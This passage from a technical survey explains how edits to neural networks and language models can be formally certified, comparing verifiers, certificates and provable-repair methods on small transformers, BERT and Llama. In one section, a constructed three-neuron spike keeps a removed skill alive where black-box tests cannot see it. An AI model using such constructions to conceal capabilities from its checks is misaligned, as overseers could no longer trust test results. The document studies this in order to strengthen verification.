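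The rows for stopping and negation are also a problem because they allow more than one answer. "Anything except Rome" means that at least one other token must score higher than Rome, and a linear program can't express "at least one". As with the aircraft network's two allowed advisories, the editor would have to choose one token, such as Paris, and require it to score higher than Rome, which is stricter than necessary.

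If no change to the chosen layer can satisfy every row on the list, the solver proves it. For the listed prompts, that proof would confirm the conflict that Yan and colleagues infer from similarities between keys, by showing that this layer can't both give the paraphrases the new answer and keep the Louvre in Paris. In a transformer, the method applies directly only to the final output matrix, because an edit to any earlier layer passes through nonlinear layers.

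The model can help write a fuller specification of the edit. *Beyond Memorization* (2026), a study of medical knowledge editing, reports that edits often generalize poorly when the target is a bare answer, and consistently generalize better when the target is an explanation written by the model. The editor still has to check that the explanations are right.

Some rows have no obvious answer. The Eiffel Tower was built for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris. If an edit moves the tower to Rome, neither the edit nor the model determines whether the fair moved too, the tower moved after the fair, or the history stays the same and contradicts the new location. If the editor leaves this question out, any answer satisfies the specification.

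## Certifying an edit after it is made

A developer who has written a specification can prove in two ways that an edit meets it. One is to use a method whose repairs are correct by construction, meaning that the proof follows from the method's rules. REASSURE works like this inside its patched regions, and so does GRACE for prompts outside every radius. The other is to make the edit with any tool and then run a verifier, a separate program that analyses the edited network and produces a certificate. A certificate is a checkable proof that a claim holds for every input in a stated set.

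Certificates could cover edits made with ROME and MEMIT, but an edit has no certificate until a verifier finds one. A verifier should find no certificate for a faulty edit, and a weak verifier may also find none for a good edit. Each further edit needs a new certificate. Verifiers are for sets of inputs that are infinite or too large to test individually, since a short list of prompts can be checked by running the model.

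### Claims about a region of inputs

*Certified Mechanistic Edits* certifies what an edit does to two skills of a small network. Each skill is a rule with a computable right answer, such as whether the input contains more opening than closing quotation marks. The network has one output score per skill, and a positive score means that the skill is active. If $g$ is the edited network, removing skill A over a region $R_A$ means

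$$g_A(x) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } x \in R_A$$

Certifying that an edit preserves skill B means proving both that the skill's score stays positive wherever the skill should be active and that it stays at or below zero wherever the skill should be inactive. The edits switch off chosen neurons, set a weight to zero, or add a constant to some neurons' inputs.

The verifier searches the region for an input that breaks the claim. It converts the weights to exact fractions, writes each ReLU as a choice between two linear cases, and runs the search with Z3, a solver for logical and arithmetic constraints. If Z3 proves that no such input exists, the claim holds for the whole region. Otherwise Z3 returns an input at which the edit fails.

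The verifier enlarges the claim's region by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in every direction, and the certified radius is the largest $\varepsilon$ for which the claim still holds. In one two-input network, skill B should be active when the second input is above 0.5. The claim covers values of that input from 0.6 to 1, and after the edit its certified radius is 0.0961, so the proof extends down to 0.5039. Each query halves the interval that contains the radius, so twelve queries are enough to locate a radius between 0 and 1 to within 0.001.

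These claims are about exact arithmetic, but a running program rounds its numbers. The rounding error is about $10^{-13}$ in these networks, so most of the proofs require a somewhat larger margin.

### Three neurons that pass every test

According to Proposition 3 of the paper, no finite deterministic black-box test can certify removal over a continuous region. A black-box test uses only the network's outputs. In the proof, the skill remains in a narrow spike of the kind mentioned earlier, which is zero at every tested input.

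Suppose the region runs from 0 to 1 in the first input $x_0$, and the tester tries 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Three neurons can produce a spike between 0.4 and 0.6:

$$t(x_0) = 10\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - 0.4) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - 0.6)\big]$$

Lowering the constant in skill A's score by 0.5 then hides the spike from the tester:

| $x_0$ | Spike | Skill A's score after the edit |
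|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | -0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0 | -0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | -0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | -0.5 |

Before the edit, the network also has ordinary neurons that make skill A work throughout the region. The edit switches these off and leaves the spike. Every tested input now gives -0.5, but skill A is still active between 0.45 and 0.55. The spike doesn't affect skill B, so even a solver that checks preservation certifies the edit.

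Choosing each test input after seeing the earlier answers doesn't help. Suppose a deterministic procedure approves a network from which an edit has removed the skill. Someone can then add a spike that is zero at every input the procedure tried. The procedure will get the same answers, so it will approve the altered network too.

The paper demonstrates this on a two-input network. The skill is inactive at all 40,401 points of a 201 × 201 grid and at 300 random inputs, but Z3 returns an input at which it is still active. The band where the skill survives is 0.0006 wide and lies between grid points 0.002 apart.

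Ordinary training can also produce such edits. In the paper's search of 320 trained networks, 80 for each number of inputs from two to five, three edits passed a full grid, 1,000 random inputs and the preservation checks although the skill survived. All three were in networks with four or five inputs. Each surviving pocket was so small that two million random inputs missed it.

The proposition has limits, and they matter for language models:

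- *Randomized testers.* Nobody can place a spike to avoid inputs that the tester hasn't drawn yet. In the example above, the grid spacing implies a region 0.4 wide, so the band covers 0.15% of it. If the tester draws inputs uniformly from the region, 300 of them miss the band 64% of the time, but 3,000 miss it only about 1% of the time. A random test therefore gives only a probabilistic bound.
- *White-box analysis.* Z3 finds the survivor because it works from the weights. Even partial knowledge of the network can make a grid sufficient. In the six-point example, every input is within 0.1 of a tested one, so a proof that the score never changes by more than 5 per unit of input would establish removal. The spike changes by 10 per unit.
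- *Finite prompt lists.* The spike needs untested inputs to hide between. A tester who runs every prompt on a list leaves none.

The result also doesn't estimate how often edits by real editors hide a survivor. Strictly, it applies to regions of hidden states, such as GRACE's balls, and not to prompts, which are separate points. Sampling points from a ball can't certify the model's answer for the whole ball.

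### The size of the certified transformers

The networks in these proofs are tiny. The table lists the three transformers. Each radius measures noise added to the token embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for its input tokens.

| Transformer | Verifier | Noise dimensions | Removal radius | Preservation radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 wide, 2 heads, simplified attention | Z3 | 48 | 0.0156 | 0.0125 |
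| 8 wide, 2 heads, adds numbers modulo 5 | Z3 | 40 | At least 0.05 | At least 0.002 |
| 64 wide, 4 heads, 2 layers, standard attention | CROWN | 448 | 0.0091 | 0.0079 and 0.0098 |

The width is the number of entries in a hidden state. For GPT-2 XL it is 1,600, and the model has 48 layers.

For the first transformer, one Z3 query covers every possible sequence of six tokens, because it allows any weighted average of the token embeddings at each position, including the real tokens. The edit reduced skill B's certified radius from 0.0344 to 0.0125, which a test on real prompts would have missed because the skill still worked on every sequence.

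Exact proofs don't scale much further. Z3 took 230 seconds to check one claim about an unedited single-head transformer of width 8, with six tokens and noise of up to 0.005. At width 12, the same check exceeded the 300-second limit.

Standard attention involves exponentials and divisions, which Z3's linear arithmetic can't represent exactly. For the third transformer, the paper therefore uses CROWN, which computes linear upper and lower bounds on the output, layer by layer, for a whole ball of inputs. CROWN never proves a false claim but can fail to prove a true one. The paper's search for inputs that break each claim found one for removal at a radius of 0.03, so the true radius is between 0.0091 and 0.03.

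Changing one token moves the embedding by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius, so these balls contain no other prompt. Certifying a noise ball around the Louvre prompt would not cover the same question with one word changed.

### BlockCert: how far the outputs move

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) uses the word "certificate" in a different sense. The method copies the weights of a transformer block into a simple format, runs the copy on recorded prompts and saves a file containing the largest error, the share of tokens that the copy reproduces to within a tolerance, and hashes that identify the exact weights. Anyone can rerun the check. For TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, the check used one set of four prompts (90 tokens) and one set of ten (251 tokens). Andric acknowledges that the certificates give no guarantee for other inputs.

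A theorem, which Andric checked with the proof assistant Lean, combines the errors of the separate blocks. If block $i$ and its replacement never differ by more than $\varepsilon_i$, and no block $j$ stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor $L_j$, then the whole models differ by at most

$$\sum_i \Big(\varepsilon_i \prod_{j>i} L_j\Big)$$

The theorem requires both bounds for all inputs, whereas the certificates measure the errors only on the recorded prompts.

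Andric applied the same tools to an edit that scaled the output of feed-forward block 15 in TinyLlama down to 33% of its strength. In a small test, the edited model refused 3 of 12 harmful requests, up from none before the edit, and still answered the harmless ones. The edit changed the block's output by up to 4.26 and the final hidden state by up to 42.23.

These two numbers measure how far the model's internal state moved, which reveals little about its answers. The final state moved a long way, yet the model still did not properly refuse nine of the twelve harmful requests. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* also objects that an output can move a lot while the unwanted skill remains, and that a small movement can damage another skill.

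Andric's figures also show how loose a proof about later layers can be. The edit's effect grew about tenfold between block 15 and the output. The bounds on $L_j$ for five of TinyLlama's blocks range from about 160,000 to 600,000. Even if each of the six blocks after the edited one had a bound of only 100,000, the theorem would allow a final change of about $4 \times 10^{30}$. The bounds also rely on calculations for feed-forward blocks that are valid only within a distance of 1, and the edit moves the state farther than that.

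### How far provable repair has reached on transformers

Most provable repair of transformers avoids this difficulty by editing only the last layers. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur edit only the final layer. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them like tokens. Its final layer is a matrix that converts the last hidden state into one score per class. Because everything before this matrix stays fixed, the scores are linear in its weights, so point repair's linear program applies.

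With 1,000 classes, the standard program ran out of memory above 700 images. Nawas and colleagues' method, PRoViT, changes only the weights of classes that occur in the repair set. All other classes keep their old scores, so one inequality per image covers them all by requiring the correct class to beat the highest of those old scores. For 700 images, this reduced the time from 28,115 seconds to 261.

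In its largest runs, PRoViT repaired models on 10,000 weather-corrupted photographs from 20 classes. On ViT-L/32, which has about 300 million parameters, a version that begins with a round of fine-tuning took 3,576 seconds. Accuracy fell by 0.74 points on ordinary images and rose by 37.76 points on other corrupted images of the same classes. Fine-tuning the whole model until it classified all 2,000 listed images correctly lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 76.97% to 0.17%.

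PRoViT's shortcut would also shrink the linear program for a language model's output matrix, though Nawas and colleagues leave language tasks to future work. The 50 million inequalities for the 1,000 Eiffel Tower prompts would fall to about 11,000 if the answers used only ten different tokens. In models that also use this matrix to look up input tokens, a developer would first have to separate the two uses. Drawdown might not be low. The same method worked badly on two older kinds of image classifier, and Nawas and colleagues don't know why.

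*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) introduces PREPARED, which extends repair to regions without listing their corners. It computes upper and lower bounds on the output as functions of the new weights. If an input $x$ lies between 1 and 2 and its new weight is $w$, the product $xw$ is at most the larger of $w$ and $2w$. Two linear inequalities express this bound exactly for any $w$. In later layers the input bounds also depend on the edit, and multiplying them by unknown weights would make the problem nonlinear, so PREPARED keeps those weights fixed and changes only the biases. The user can confine the edit to the last few layers, and the size of the linear program then depends only on those layers.

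Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on a 12-layer version of BERT that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The repaired model provably gives the right label for every input in a small box around each sentence it was repaired for. With a radius of 0.0001, PREPARED repaired the model for 66 sentences in 981 seconds, and test accuracy fell from 84.07% to 83.52%. With a radius of 0.0005, it repaired the model for 26 sentences in 326 seconds, and accuracy fell to 82.42%.

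The change was smaller than it appears from these figures. Tao and Thakur included only sentences that their verifier could handle, and the verifier had already certified 60 of the 66 before the edit. In the second set it had certified 24 or 25 of the 26 (the text and the table give different counts). The boxes are also far too small to contain a reworded sentence.

The study also tested editing first and certifying afterwards, by fine-tuning the model until a verifier confirmed the property. On BERT, this took 12,108 seconds and ended with 52 of the 66 sentences certified, fewer than before the edit. The verifier is incomplete, so more of the sentences may have been correct. PREPARED solved all 423 problems from a verification competition in at most 45 seconds each, while fine-tuning with a verifier solved 185 within a ten-minute limit.

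*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) covers larger language models, but for a different property. Its method, ProGrad, constrains gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. Researchers use gradients to estimate how much each token contributed to a prediction. For a given list of sentences, ProGrad edits a model so that these estimates are provably within a tolerance of those from a larger model.

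ProGrad met all its constraints on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. With 200 sentences, it took 10 minutes on Llama and 32 minutes on Qwen. The guarantee covers only the listed sentences and doesn't cover the model's answers. Making Llama's gradients resemble those of a better model did not improve its accuracy on the sentiment task, which fell from 60.55% to 59.63%.

The table lists the largest set of inputs for each method and model.

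| Method | Property proved | Model | Inputs covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRoViT | Right label | ViT-L/32 | 10,000 separate images | 3,576 s |
| PREPARED | Right label throughout each box | 12-layer BERT | 66 boxes, radius 0.0001 | 981 s |
| ProGrad | Token contributions within 0.1 of a larger model's | Llama-3.2-1B | 200 separate sentences | About 600 s |
| ProGrad | The same | Qwen3-1.7B | 200 separate sentences | About 1,920 s |

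ProRepair, introduced in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (2025), guides its repair with a box that approximates the preimage of the allowed outputs, which is the set of hidden states that the rest of the network turns into an allowed output. It also refines the property to be proved, which allows more precise corrections. A box that lies entirely inside the preimage would be useful for certifying edits, because a verifier would then only have to show that inputs in the region produce hidden states inside the box. In a language model, however, later layers also read the other tokens, so the box would have to cover their hidden states too.

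### What certifying each editor would take

None of these papers certifies an edit by ROME, MEMIT, GRACE or SERAC. The following sketches are inferences from how the editors work.

For ROME, take a region around the Louvre prompt and the claim that "Paris" stays the top answer. A verifier could proceed in three steps:

1. Compute bounds on the keys that the region produces at each token. The layers below the edit are unchanged, so these bounds also serve for other edits to the same layer.
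2. Compute the largest share of the edit that any of these keys receives. The share is linear in the key, so this step is exact. In the two-entry example with the share $0.8k_1 + 0.2k_2$, suppose $k_1$ lies between 0.1 and 0.2 and $k_2$ between -0.1 and 0.1. The share then lies between 0.06 and 0.18.
3. Carry the resulting range of hidden states through the remaining layers and check that "Paris" still has the highest score.

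The third step is the obstacle. Multiplying one worst-case factor per layer gives useless bounds, as BlockCert's figures show. Computing bounds for the particular region, as CROWN does, makes them much tighter, but the largest transformer that *Certified Mechanistic Edits* certifies this way has two layers. A ROME edit at the 18th layer of GPT-2 XL leaves 30 layers above it.

Editing a later layer would shorten the proof. Hase and colleagues found that ROME could change facts in GPT-J at almost any layer they tried, so there is some freedom to choose the layer, although the edit may work less well on paraphrases. MEMIT is harder to certify because it edits several layers, and each edit also shifts the keys that reach the next edited layer. AlphaEdit's exact protection would not help with a box of keys that extends in every direction. Such a box can't fit inside the lower-dimensional subspace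 that AlphaEdit protects, so part of the box would receive some of the edit.

For GRACE, a verifier only has to show that all of the Louvre region's hidden states lie outside every radius, without analysing later layers. Suppose the verifier has bounds $l_i \le q_i \le u_i$ on each entry of the hidden state $q$. The smallest and largest possible distances from a key $k$ are then

$$d_{min}^2 = \sum_i \max(l_i - k_i,\; k_i - u_i,\; 0)^2, \qquad d_{max}^2 = \sum_i \max(|l_i - k_i|,\; |u_i - k_i|)^2$$

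For a key at (0, 0) with a radius of 1, there are three possible results:

| Bounds on $q_1$ | Bounds on $q_2$ | $d_{min}$ | $d_{max}$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.3 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 1.08 | 1.53 | Outside the radius, so the gate stays closed |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | -0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Inside the radius |
| 0.5 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | Undecided |

If the result is undecided, the verifier could split the region and try again. The bounds can be reused for later edits, as SERAC's embedding classifier can.

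The bounds have to be tight, because small uncertainties add up over many entries. If each of 1,600 entries can vary by $h$ in either direction, a hidden state can lie up to $40h$ from the centre of its box. Proving that the whole region lies within a radius of 1 of the key therefore requires $h$ to be below 0.025, even if the key is exactly at the centre. Proving that the gate opens does not prove that the answer is correct, because later layers still process the rest of the prompt. With several keys, the verifier would also have to show that the right one is nearest throughout the region.

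WISE could use the same bounds on the keys, because its gate depends on the length of a vector that is linear in the key. If the largest possible length is at or below the threshold, the gate stays closed for the whole region.

For SERAC, the proof only has to show that the scope classifier treats every point in the Louvre region as out of scope. The BERT result suggests that verifiers can handle classifiers of roughly this kind, but only on boxes much smaller than a one-word change. A region that includes rewordings would have to span the embeddings of different words, and the BERT result does not show that the bounds would still be useful at that size.
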